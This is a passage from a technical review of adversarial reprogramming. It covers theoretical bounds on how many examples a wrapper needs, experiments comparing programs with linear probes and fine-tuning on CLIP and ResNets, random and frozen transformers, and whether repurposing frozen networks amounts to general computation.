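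Chung and colleagues report that two of their three types of network followed the theory. They attribute the deviation of the third type, plain convolutional networks, to a violated assumption. The results show at best a loose connection between source and target performance. Source accuracy also can't explain the AlexNet results. The ImageNet version was much easier to reprogram, even though a network trained on ten digits normally makes far fewer errors on its own task than AlexNet makes on ImageNet.

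The team also tested networks built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They froze CLIP, trained a small convolutional network on top of it to classify ImageNet-10, then froze that network too and reprogrammed the combination. As the small network grew from one layer to four, source accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by three points with the fully connected layer and by just over one point with a frame.

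### Broader source training in other comparisons

In the CLIP experiment, the level of accuracy is more interesting than the effect of depth. A frame reached 46.6 to 50.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CLIP, compared with 7 to 16% with the networks trained only on ImageNet-10. CLIP's varied training is one possible explanation, but CLIP also added a ResNet-50 to the source network, and the team didn't test an untrained copy of it.

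Bahng and colleagues found a similar contrast on 12 image datasets. Reprogrammed vision networks trailed linear probes on the same networks by about 40 percentage points on average. Reprogrammed CLIP came close to its linear probe, and beat it by 23 points on house numbers and by 15.4 points on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Again, the networks differ in more than breadth. A CLIP user can write the target classes as text, while an ordinary classifier's labels are fixed and may have nothing to do with the task.

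Li and colleagues compared two source networks that both return 1,000 logits. Their fitted mapping did about ten points better on average with the ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs than with the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. This gap can't come from a larger choice of labels. It could come from the Instagram photographs or from the much larger network, and the study didn't include a ResNet-18 trained on Instagram, which would have helped separate the two. The programs had stayed at their starting values, so the gap mostly reflects the quality of the networks' features.

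In one case, narrow training seems to have been worse than none. *Generalizing to Out-of-Sample Degradations via Model Reprogramming* (2024) took Res12, a network trained to correct one kind of damage in photographs, such as haze or blur, and reprogrammed it to correct other kinds. An untrained Res12 gave better results than the trained one when both stayed frozen. The paper suggests that random weights contain "unorganized knowledge" that isn't tied to any task, but it doesn't test this. The finding is compatible with Englert and Lazić's proof that training can make a network harder to reprogram.

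It is weak evidence about the source network, though, because powerful trainable modules processed the picture before and after Res12. The researchers measured quality in decibels, where higher means a closer match to the undamaged photograph. The reprogrammed untrained network averaged between 17.3 and 20.8 decibels, depending on how they drew its random weights, while a trained Res12 without reprogramming averaged 19.2. Removing the input module lowered the best result to 18.2, and enlarging the output module raised it to 21.4. The researchers didn't remove Res12 itself, so the modules may have done much of the repair.

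## What a frozen classifier cannot be made to do

A reprogrammed network can perform badly because no better program exists, because the search missed it, or because there were too few training examples. Most experiments so far can't show which cause is responsible. Ye and colleagues (2026) separate the causes with proofs and with experiments small enough to try every possible wrapper. They focus on source networks that return only hard labels.

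### Reaching labels and renaming them

With hard labels, the wrapper's input transformation g determines which source label each target example gets, and its output mapping h then renames the labels.

Ye and colleagues measure each part by counting. Take ten target images and two possible answers, which makes 1,024 ways of answering. Suppose the available programs can produce only 20 different patterns of source labels on these images, and the mapping can rename each pattern in at most four ways. The wrapper can then produce at most 20 × 4 = 80 of the 1,024 patterns of answers. In general, for m target images,

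patterns of answers ≤ A(m) · B(m)

where A(m) is the largest number of source-label patterns that the programs can reach on any m images, and B(m) is the largest number of ways to rename one of those patterns.

A wrapper that could produce all 1,024 patterns could fit any answers to the ten images, including random ones, so its success on those images would not be evidence that it works on new ones. A wrapper limited to 80 patterns would rarely fit random answers, so a good fit is better evidence of a real regularity.

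### How many examples a wrapper needs

The main theorem limits the estimation error, which is the gap between the learned wrapper and the best available one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples,

estimation error ≤ η + 4√6 · √((ln A(2n) + ln B(2n) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where η is the amount by which the wrapper's training error exceeds the lowest that any available wrapper achieves. A poor search therefore shows up as a large η. The training examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the test examples. The source network can be any fixed classifier. Because the formula contains the logarithm of A · B, the costs of a flexible input transformation and a flexible mapping add up instead of multiplying.

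For programs that add a pattern with p adjustable values, Ye and colleagues turn this into an explicit number of examples. To bring the estimation error within ε of η, a user needs roughly

(c·p + d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The number d is the most source labels for which the mapping can freely and independently choose between two answers, so it is 0 for a fixed table. The constant c is 1 for a linear source model and L + 1 for a fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers. Ye and colleagues haven't proved a similar rate for convolutional networks or transformers, which make up most of the networks that researchers have reprogrammed.

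The formula also greatly overestimates how much training data is needed. The 2018 frame for Inception V3 has 265,851 adjustable values. Even if that network were linear, the theorem's constants would require tens of billions of training digits to guarantee an estimation error of ten percentage points. In practice, MNIST's 60,000 were enough. So the theorem identifies quantities that can matter, but it doesn't explain why programs generalise as well as they do.

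Ye and colleagues show that neither the input term nor the output term can be dropped in general, using a family of tasks that they constructed for the purpose. The source classifier in it is just a lookup table, and there are a + b target inputs. For each of the first a inputs, the input transformation chooses between two source inputs, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Each of the remaining b inputs always gets a source label of its own, and the mapping decides whether that label means 0 or 1. The learner therefore has to settle a + b independent yes-or-no choices, from training answers that are right only slightly more often than wrong. With at least a + b training examples, every learning method has an expected estimation error of at least about

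0.049 · √((a + b)/n)

on some task in this family.

This lower limit shrinks with n at the same rate as the upper one, but its constant is much smaller. With 20 choices and 2,000 examples, the lower limit is 0.5 percentage points, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 90 points above η. The lower limit applies only to the constructed family, so another source network and wrapper might need far fewer examples.

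### Two sources of the remaining error

Even with unlimited examples and a perfect search, some error may remain. To see where this approximation error comes from, fix an input transformation g and compare three error rates:

- E_best is the lowest error of any classifier at all, which is above zero if some examples are ambiguous.
- E_free(g) is the lowest error with this g when every source label may stand for any answer.
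- E_H(g) is the lowest error with this g and only the mappings that the user permits.

E_free(g) can't be lower than E_best, because a wrapped network is itself a classifier. E_H(g) can't be lower than E_free(g), because the permitted mappings are a selection from all mappings. Subtracting and adding E_free(g) gives

E_H(g) − E_best = [E_free(g) − E_best] + [E_H(g) − E_free(g)]

The first bracket is the information lost in the source labels, and the second is the error added by restricting the mapping. The approximation error is the minimum of their sum over all available input transformations.

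Suppose a wrapped network labels every handwritten 1 and every handwritten 7 "goldfish", and gives each of the other eight digits its own label. If all ten digits are equally common, 20% of the images are labeled "goldfish". Whether that label is mapped to 1 or to 7, half of these images get the wrong answer, so the error is 10%. Mapping the labels to digits differently won't reduce this error, and neither will more examples, because the label is the same for both digits and only a change to the input transformation can separate them.

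Now suppose the 1s come out as "goldfish" and the 7s as "white shark", but the fixed table maps both labels to 1. The error is again 10%, but this time the restricted mapping causes all of it, and correcting one table entry removes it.

Both kinds of error can occur together. In the earlier example with 100 dogs and 100 cats, a one-to-one table on hard labels had an error of 35%, and a free mapping reduced it to 15%. If a perfect classifier is possible, the one-to-one restriction accounts for 20 percentage points of the original error and lost information for the other 15.

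Ye and colleagues checked the split on an artificial task with an unavoidable error of 10%. In one version, the source classifier gave the same label to inputs with opposite answers. In the other, it kept the inputs apart, but the mapping had wrong entries that the learner couldn't change. With two of the eight pairs of inputs affected, the error settled at 20% in both versions by 512 examples and was still 20% with 8,192, so total accuracy alone couldn't have distinguished them. In estimates from a separate sample, lost information accounted for 9.8 of the ten extra percentage points in the first version, and restriction accounted for all ten in the second.

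They also prove that the approximation error is at most the sum of the source network's error, a measure of how much this error changes on wrapped target examples, and a mismatch term. The mismatch term measures how often the correct source label of a wrapped example, once renamed, differs from the correct target answer. The Voice2Series theorem had no such term, which is why it seemed to imply that a network could predict coin tosses.

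The new bound is hard to apply to a digit wrapped in a frame of noise, because such a picture has no correct ImageNet label. If wrapped examples never occur in the source data, one can define their "correct" labels as whatever the network outputs. The bound then reduces to how often the wrapped network disagrees with the best classifier, plus twice the source error, so the user might as well measure the wrapped network's accuracy directly.

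### Odd or even on rotated digits

The analysis includes one experiment with real networks, in which Ye and colleagues trained three fully connected networks and three small convolutional ones on upright MNIST digits. The networks had error rates of 1.1 to 2.3% on upright validation digits. The team then froze them and allowed access only to the predicted digit. The target task was to classify digits rotated by 90 degrees as odd or even.

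The wrapper's input transformation either left the image alone or rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Its output mapping was either a threshold rule, such as "5 and above is odd, everything else is even", or any of the 1,024 ways to call each of the ten digits odd or even. There were few enough combinations for a computer to try them all, so a failed search can't explain any of the results. The table gives average test errors in per cent after 50 and 3,200 training examples.

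| Input transformation | Output mapping | Fully connected, 50 | Fully connected, 3,200 | Convolutional, 50 | Convolutional, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Threshold | 47.0 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| None | Any | 44.2 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 35.4 |
| Four rotations | Threshold | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| Four rotations | Any | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Four rotations, untrained network | Any | not reported | 43.6 | not reported | 50.8 |

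With both parts free, 50 examples were enough, and the rotation selected in every run was 270 degrees. Added to the original 90 degrees, this made a full turn, which left the digits upright. The network then recognised them as it had been trained to, and the table turned 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 into "even" and the rest into "odd", so nothing in the network computed whether a number is odd. The error is lower than the networks' error on ordinary digits, presumably because mistaking a 3 for a 5 doesn't change the answer.

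When either part was restricted, more examples reduced the error slightly before it levelled off at 34 to 44%. The threshold results also show that the best input transformation depends on the mapping. With upright digits, the best threshold rule calls 0 even and everything else odd, which is wrong for 2, 4, 6 and 8, or about 40% of the images. The wrappers with four rotations and a threshold had lower errors, 36.1 and 33.5%. The networks misread upright digits too rarely to account for that improvement, so the selected rotation must have left the digits sideways or upside down, where the networks' mistakes happened to make a threshold rule more accurate.

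Always answering "odd" would give an error of 49.3%, and the untrained networks did only slightly better or worse than that. Ye and colleagues conclude that a capable wrapper helps only if the source network already separates what the task requires. But they tested only one untrained network of each type, and four rotations give a wrapper very little control. Full-size programs have reprogrammed random networks, so the conclusion applies to this wrapper, not to random weights in general.

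### At most ten bits per answer

Whatever the wrapper, a hard label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of information, and one chosen from ten carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

A mapping can turn K source labels into at most K different answers. If the target task has N equally common classes and N is larger than K, accuracy can't exceed K/N. A network that outputs only the ten digits could therefore correctly classify at most 9.8% of photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, and at most 2.5% of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, however good the adversarial program. With hard labels, a two-label filter for unsuitable images could in principle separate "autism" from "no autism", but it could not return all five grades of an eye disease.

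Most failures occur well below this ceiling. Telling odd from even takes one bit, and the digit networks had 3.32 bits available when they failed on sideways digits. The ceiling also largely disappears when the user can see the logits. A list of 1,000 scores, stored with 32 bits each, could carry up to 32,000 bits, so success then depends on whether the scores contain the right information and whether the mapping can extract it. Repeated calls also raise the ceiling. Two calls with different programs can return up to 19.9 bits, but the user then has to store and combine the answers, so the wrapper does more of the computation.

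### A fixed number of steps

Each answer also involves a fixed amount of computation. In the fully connected digit network, an image with 784 pixels passes through hidden layers of 256 and 128 units to ten outputs, which takes

784 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 234,752

multiplications for every image. A program changes the numbers that go into these multiplications. It can't add a layer, run one twice or save an intermediate result for the next image. A method that keeps working until it finds an answer, such as trying every path through a maze, has to fit into this fixed sequence or it can't run at all.

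For ReLU networks, the fixed sequence puts an exact limit on how often the result can change as the input varies. Suppose the target input is a single number x, the input transformation sets every pixel to a multiple of x plus a constant, and the user compares the scores of two labels. As x rises, the input to each of the 256 units in the first hidden layer changes at a constant rate, so each unit switches on or off at most once, which divides the range of x into at most 257 stretches. Within each stretch, each of the 128 units in the next layer can also switch at most once, giving at most 257 × 129 = 33,153 stretches. On each of these, the difference between the two scores changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign at most once.

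A program of this kind can therefore make the answer change at most 33,153 times. Labeling every whole number from 1 to 100,000 as odd or even would take 99,999 changes, so no such program can do it. Another hidden layer of 128 units would raise the limit to over four million, because each layer multiplies it. Ye and colleagues use the same kind of count in their proof for ReLU networks, but they count how units switch as the program changes, rather than as the target input changes.

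### Linear probes and fine-tuning on CLIP

An ImageNet network has more than enough labels for 102 kinds of flowers, so a shortage of labels can't explain why programs classify them badly. Comparing programs with linear probes and fine-tuning on the same source network gives a better idea of what the programs leave unused. These comparisons don't prove that better programs are impossible, since the search may have missed them.

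In 2022, Bahng and colleagues tested all three methods on CLIP. The table gives accuracies in per cent for five of their 12 datasets, and the average for all 12. In CLEVR, the task is to count the objects. "Text only" means that the user writes the class names and trains nothing.

| Method | Flowers | Scenes | Satellite images | House numbers | CLEVR | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
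| Text only | 61.9 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 54.2 |
| Text and program | 70.3 | 60.6 | 96.4 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Linear probe | 96.9 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 83.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.4 | 64.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |

Fine-tuning beat the program on all 12 datasets, and the linear probe beat it on nine. On the flower dataset, the network's features already distinguish nearly all the classes, but the program uses little of this information and trailed the probe by almost 27 points. On the house-number dataset and CLEVR, the program beat the probe but was still 7 to 13 points worse than fine-tuning.

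Programs trailed the other methods by less when the test images came from different hospitals, places or cameras than the training images. On three such datasets, they were on average 4.5 points behind the linear probe and 3.5 behind fine-tuning. On tissue samples from unfamiliar hospitals, the program did best, with 89.8% against 84.9% for the probe and 83.3% for fine-tuning. Bahng and colleagues suggest that frozen weights keep the network from learning accidental patterns in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe leaves the weights frozen too.

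AutoVP, released in 2024, chooses the type of program, the source network and the output mapping separately for each task. When Li and colleagues reran it in 2026 on the flower classification task, using CLIP and 16 training images per class, it reached 81.5%. Their own fitted mapping, without a trained program, reached 94.0% on the same task. So even a system that searches over designs can fail to recover information that a linear function of the network's outputs can recover.

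### Harder datasets

Li and colleagues' 2026 results also include tasks with many similar classes. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with an overlay. The two columns for programs trained over 200 passes come from earlier work by Cai and colleagues. The fitted mapping is in effect a linear probe.

| Target task | Program (200 passes), one-to-one table | Program (200 passes), trained linear layer | Fitted mapping, untrained program | Fitted mapping, program trained up to 20 passes |
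|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 car models | 3.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| 397 kinds of scene | 13.4 | 32.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Textures | 29.0 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 43 traffic signs | 76.8 | 89.5 | 75.9 | 84.5 |
| House numbers | 78.3 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 84.7 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 43.2 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.9 |

On cars, scenes and textures, a trained program with a one-to-one table scores 33 to 39 points lower than a linear function of the same network's ordinary outputs. Ye and colleagues extend their split of the error to logits and linear mappings, and by that analysis the restricted mapping is the main problem on these three tasks. With a good mapping, training the program adds less than one point.

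House numbers are again the exception, since changing the input adds 24 points. On traffic signs, the program adds almost nine points, and a linear layer trained together with the program for 200 passes does even better. This suggests that 20 passes probably weren't enough to find the best program.

On the cars, the choice of source network affects accuracy more than the program does. With a frame, the fitted mapping reached 34.9% on ResNet-18 and 71.1% on the larger ResNeXt-101, and training the program added 2.2 and 1.1 points respectively. Classifying aircraft models was hard even for CLIP. With 16 training images per class and a vision transformer as CLIP's image network, a single program reached 24.3% and a recent method with several programs reached 26.1%. The fitted mapping reached 36.6% without a trained program.

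Li and colleagues' main comparisons leave out fine-tuning, so they don't show how much accuracy a user loses on these harder tasks by keeping the weights fixed. Supporters of reprogramming usually justify the loss on the grounds that the method takes fewer resources. Ye, Cai and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that the number of values to train depends on the size of the target task's inputs and outputs rather than on the size of the network. For a vision transformer adapted to satellite images, reprogramming trained fewer values than most forms of fine-tuning.

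Training fewer values doesn't necessarily take less computation. On the flower dataset, AutoVP took 46 minutes to train, while Li and colleagues' mapping took 17 seconds and was 12.5 points more accurate.

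## Whether success shows general computation

An ImageNet classifier that can also classify digits or grade eye disease seems to have more capability than its training task required. "General computation" can mean three things here. The network may have learned features that are useful far beyond its source task. It may provide a generic nonlinear transformation, which a random network could provide just as well. Or it may be programmable, meaning that suitable inputs can make it compute an open-ended range of functions. A single accuracy figure is usually compatible with all three.

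### What each claim predicts

The usual explanation for successful reprogramming is that it reuses features the classifier has already learned. Ye and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that an ImageNet classifier has learned to respond to edges, textures, parts and objects. An added pattern might make medical images activate whichever of these responses help with a diagnosis. The best support comes from comparisons that change only the source training. For example, AlexNet was much more accurate on digits after training on ImageNet than after narrower training or none.

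The case for a generic transformation rests on theory about random networks. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that their poor results with untrained networks may seem surprising, because work on very wide networks suggests that tasks don't require specially trained weights in the middle layers. If a network mixes its input in enough nonlinear ways, some of the mixtures will separate the target classes, whatever the source task was.

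The most ambitious claim is that a trained network can be programmed, much as a processor's circuits stay fixed while the program determines what they compute. To support this, Elsayed and colleagues cite Raghu and co-authors, who showed that as an input moves along a one-dimensional path, the number of different output patterns can grow exponentially with the network's depth, depending on its settings. A deep network with fixed weights can therefore have a huge number of behaviours for a program to select.

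The claims predict different results when researchers change the network or the task.

| What the network provides | Network removed | Weights randomised | Source training narrowed | Task made harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls clearly | Accuracy falls if useful features are lost | The trained network's lead over a random one grows, if its features suit the task |
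| A generic transformation | Accuracy falls to what the wrapper achieves alone | Little change, if the weights are well scaled | Little change | Trained and random networks decline together |
| Programmability | Accuracy falls | Depends on whether random weights can follow a program | Depends on whether narrow training leaves this ability intact | Longer programs keep accuracy high |

Removing the network, as in the forecasting experiments with Time-LLM, can't distinguish among the three claims, and more than one of them may be true. A test of programmability has to check whether new and longer programs keep working.

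### A language model applied to images and proteins

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct comparisons of trained and random weights. It used GPT-2, a 12-layer language model. Like other transformers, GPT-2 represents its input as a sequence of tokens and alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately.

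Lu's team froze the attention and feedforward layers and trained new linear layers at the input and output. They also trained the vectors that mark each token's position and the settings of the layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector. In total, they trained about 106,000 values, less than 0.1% of the model. Tokens could exchange information only through the frozen attention layers, so the trained parts couldn't combine distant pieces of the input by themselves.

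The normalisation settings change values inside the network, so this is more than a wrapper of the form h(f(g(x))). When Lu and colleagues left these settings frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 61.5% with the text-trained weights and from 61.7% to 55.0% with random ones.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for six of the seven tasks. In the memory task, the model receives five strings of 1,000 bits and has to restore one of them after half its bits are hidden. ListOps consists of nested operations on lists of digits, such as finding a maximum. The protein task has 1,195 possible answers. The seventh task, comparing two short bit strings, was so easy that every version reached 100%.

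| Frozen weights | Bit memory | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 in patches | CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on text | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Trained on images | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Trained on bit memory | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Random, with the text model's statistics | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
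| Random | 75.8 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |

Models trained on text outperform those with ordinary random weights on all six tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on text gives the attention layers properties suited to "universal computation". They define this term as the ability to learn useful representations for many kinds of data, which is much weaker than being able to run any program.

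The fourth row shows how much of the benefit comes from the scale of the weights. The weights are random, but their mean and spread in each layer match those of the trained model. This recovers between half and all of the benefit on bit memory, ListOps, MNIST and proteins. On CIFAR-10 it does worse than ordinary random weights, so Lu and colleagues conclude that better starting values can't replace language training. That seems right for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the arrangement of the trained weights adds less than one point.

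A model trained on bit memory, a very narrow task, reaches 97.8% on MNIST, the same as one trained on photographs. On CIFAR-10 in patches, training on bit memory beats random weights by only 0.9 points, whereas training on photographs beats them by 10.8. On proteins, both kinds of training do worse than random weights. Lu's team suggest that training on text may help on this task because proteins, like sentences, consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer (2024)* treats the claim that a pretrained model is a universal encoder as an assumption to be tested, and notes that such transfer relies on some similarity between source and target knowledge.

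### Tuning the learning rate

Lu's team also reported that the frozen language model performed about as well as transformers with every weight trained on the target task. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that this result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lu's team had used the same rate for all tasks but one, and that rate was almost high enough to make full training break down. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best using separate validation data.

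They also found two faults in the ListOps data. The software cut sequences of up to 2,000 tokens down to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. The next table shows their corrected results, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 in patches | CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
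| Trained on text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, then fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trained on text, then fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The model with frozen text-trained layers scores 11.5 to 13.1 points lower than the best fully trained version on every task except MNIST, so the original claim of equal performance doesn't hold.

The comparison between the two frozen versions still holds. It separates learned features from a generic transformation better than most experiments on image classifiers, because both versions had the same architecture and trainable parts, and both were tuned. On MNIST, random weights score only half a point lower than text-trained ones. After tuning, the random transformer also does much better on this task than a linear classifier, although Lu and colleagues had described the two as similar. A generic transformation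 is clearly enough for the digits. On the other three tasks, text training adds 4.5 to 10.5 points, as one would expect if it also provides something useful that random weights lack.

A model trained on text can't have learned to recognise cats or trucks by sight, so this contribution must be more abstract. Lu and colleagues found a hint of what it is when they shortened the network and trained only the output layer and the normalisation settings. On their version of ListOps, two text-trained layers reached 36% accuracy. Two random layers reached 16%, and it took six to reach 35%. They interpret this as trained layers combining information from different tokens faster.

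### Random transformers on algorithmic tasks

Random weights do even better on some tasks with exact rules. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the two layers of an untrained transformer and trained only its embeddings. These are the vectors that represent input tokens and positions, and the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the possible output tokens.

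The table gives median test accuracies, in per cent, over ten random starts. The width is the length of each token's vector. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values and must then give the value paired with one of the markers.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 1.3 | 100 | 97.2 |
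| Retrieval | 100 | 7.5 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100 | 26.6 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Checking balanced brackets | 100 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training, and that suitable inputs make them accessible. How much this means depends on how much of the algorithm is in the embeddings. In addition modulo 199, where the sum starts again from 0 after 198, the learned embeddings arrange the numbers in circles. One can then add two numbers by adding their angles α and β, using

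cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The embeddings can store the sine and cosine of every number, which is a large part of the solution. But they represent each number separately, so the frozen layers have to multiply a value for one number by a value for the other. This doesn't require anything specific to arithmetic. For example, u·v equals ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, so a network that computes many different nonlinear functions of sums can approximate the product. Success would therefore be consistent with the frozen layers applying a generic transformation to a very good encoding.

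The bracket task is stronger evidence that the frozen layers contribute a lot, because it has only four tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100% even with random position vectors, which left only 8,192 values to train. These are too few to store an answer for every possible sequence of up to 60 brackets.

The input encoding is essential for these algorithmic tasks. Training only the output matrix gave 0.4% accuracy on new modular additions and 17.7% on retrieval, whereas in the image experiments a good output mapping often accounted for nearly all the accuracy. Zhong and Andreas explain the encoding's role as "subspace selection", in which training steers the signals into a small part of the space of possible vectors, where the random layers happen to perform the right computation. A narrow network has less space to choose from, which would explain the failures at width 16.

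Random transformers do poorly on tasks that have no rule to learn. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models of width 128 to memorise the assignments. The fully trained model learned 80.5% of them and the random one learned 4.5%. The random model had fewer trainable values, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained model.

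Later work limits how far the two-layer results extend. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports an obstacle to making earlier random models deeper and proposes a remedy. It also finds that a model can do well on language when the weights that determine which tokens attend to which are random and frozen, as long as other parts are trained. This supports the view that some parts of a transformer need little training, but the trained parts still have to learn the language.

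### Why tests of untrained networks disagree

Three studies of untrained networks seem to contradict one another.

| Study | Normalisation | What is trained | Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Default settings, in effect none | A frame | MNIST | 10.3 to 93.3 |
| Englert and Lazić | Set with 50 random images | A pattern blended with the digit | MNIST | 72.0 to 91.8 |
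| Zhong and Andreas | Computed afresh for every token | Input and output vectors | Four algorithmic tasks | 100 |

The random transformers avoided the normalisation problem that probably held back most of the 2018 networks, because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread from the vector it is processing. It doesn't use statistics saved from training, so signals keep a usable size even in an untrained network.

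The wrappers also differ in power. When a digit is placed in a fixed frame, the source network has to process the digit as it is. Trained embeddings can assign any vector to each token, so they can recode the data to suit the network, and the trained output matrix can project the result onto any direction.

The tasks matter because each of the four algorithmic problems has a short exact solution that a wide network can carry out using only a small part of its space, whereas classifying photographs has no such solution. In Rothermel and colleagues' experiments, the frozen random transformer correctly classified 98.0% of the digits but only 61.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was still about 20 points higher than that of linear classifiers on raw pixels, and similar to that of the weaker ImageNet networks of 2018, which had a much more restrictive wrapper.

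An untrained network can do an easy or highly regular task if its signals are well scaled and the wrapper is flexible enough. To extend the comparison by Rothermel and colleagues to convolutional networks, researchers could give trained and untrained ImageNet architectures the same wrapper, calibrated normalisation and a tuned search on CIFAR-10. Englert and Lazić suggested testing untrained networks on harder tasks in future work.

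### Composing simple operations

All these experiments train a new wrapper for each task on examples with known answers. With a programmable machine, anyone who knows its instructions can write a program for a new task without such examples.

Elsayed and colleagues proposed a route to general computation in 2018. Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Some designs are Turing complete, meaning that they can perform any computation a computer can, given unlimited time and memory. An attacker would only have to find inputs that make such a network increase a counter, decrease a counter, and move its attention to a different part of the input if a counter is zero. The mathematician Marvin Minsky had shown in 1961 that operations of this kind are enough for any computation.

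To add 3 and 2, for instance, the program sets two counters to these numbers. The program stops if the second counter is zero. Otherwise it decreases the second counter by one, increases the first by one, and repeats. The counters go from (3, 2) to (4, 1) to (5, 0), leaving the sum in the first. The attacker could combine the same operations into multiplication or a search without looking for new adversarial inputs.

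None of the experiments described here tests the proposal. Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed recurrent networks, but they learned a separate substitution table for each classification task. Composing operations would also require far more reliability than classification does. If each operation works 99% of the time and errors are independent, a program of 100 operations finishes without error 37% of the time, and a program of 1,000 operations does so about once in 23,000 attempts.

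### A transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that programming a transformer through its input is possible in principle. They constructed a single transformer of finite size that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt, whereas earlier proofs had constructed a different transformer for each function. The prompt depends on the function but is the same for all of the function's inputs, like the program in adversarial reprogramming.

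The prompt is a list of instructions for an imaginary machine with two tapes of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The machine can move along a tape, write in a cell, jump to another instruction depending on a cell's content, or halt. Leaving aside how the input is coded, a program that changes a single bit to its opposite could be:

- Instruction 0: if the cell contains 1, go to instruction 3.
- Instruction 1: write 1.
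- Instruction 2: halt.
- Instruction 3: write 0.
- Instruction 4: halt.

The transformer carries out the instructions one by one and records each step in intermediate output called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can work out the current state of the tapes from the earlier records. For a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps, the length of the chain needed grows no faster than t·log t.

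Qiu and colleagues also rule out trivial explanations similar to those that complicate reprogramming experiments. The transformer is finite, so it can't have memorised all of the infinitely many functions. The prompt can't contain all the answers, because it is also finite and there may be infinitely many possible inputs. The steps that encode the input and read out the answer can't be doing the computation either, because their running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input and of the answer, and some functions take longer than that to compute.

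### Why this says little about a trained classifier

Qiu and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist. They chose the weights so that the transformer would follow instructions, and they assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that selects only the highest-scoring tokens. Training a network to name objects in photographs does not favor such weights.

A classifier runs a fixed sequence of steps, so it also lacks the loop that the construction depends on. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier result that transformers without a chain of thought can't determine whether sequences of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s. An image classifier accepts only a fixed number of pixels, whereas a prompt in the proof can be as long as the function requires.

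A user could add the missing loop by calling the classifier repeatedly and feeding its answers back in. Suppose a frame makes the network compute the NAND of two bits, which is 0 if both are 1 and otherwise 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, so with enough calls and somewhere to store the results, the user could compute anything a computer can. But even a linear classifier can compute NAND, so the network contributes only a simple component, and the generality comes from the user's wiring and memory.

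Every real computer has limited memory, so it may be unfair to demand an unlimited range of functions from a neural network. This is a good reason to treat programmability as a matter of degree. A useful test would measure how the number of correct steps grows with the length of the program, and check whether people can write working programs for new tasks without another search. By that standard, the frames and patterns in the image experiments are learned solutions, each for one task.

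### What "narrow" can mean

People call a system narrow either because it was trained for a narrow task or because users can get it to do only a limited range of tasks. The first does not guarantee the second. A network trained to recognise spoken words can classify heartbeats, and one trained only to remember bits can help to read digits. A provider therefore can't tell from a network's training task alone what users will be able to do with it.

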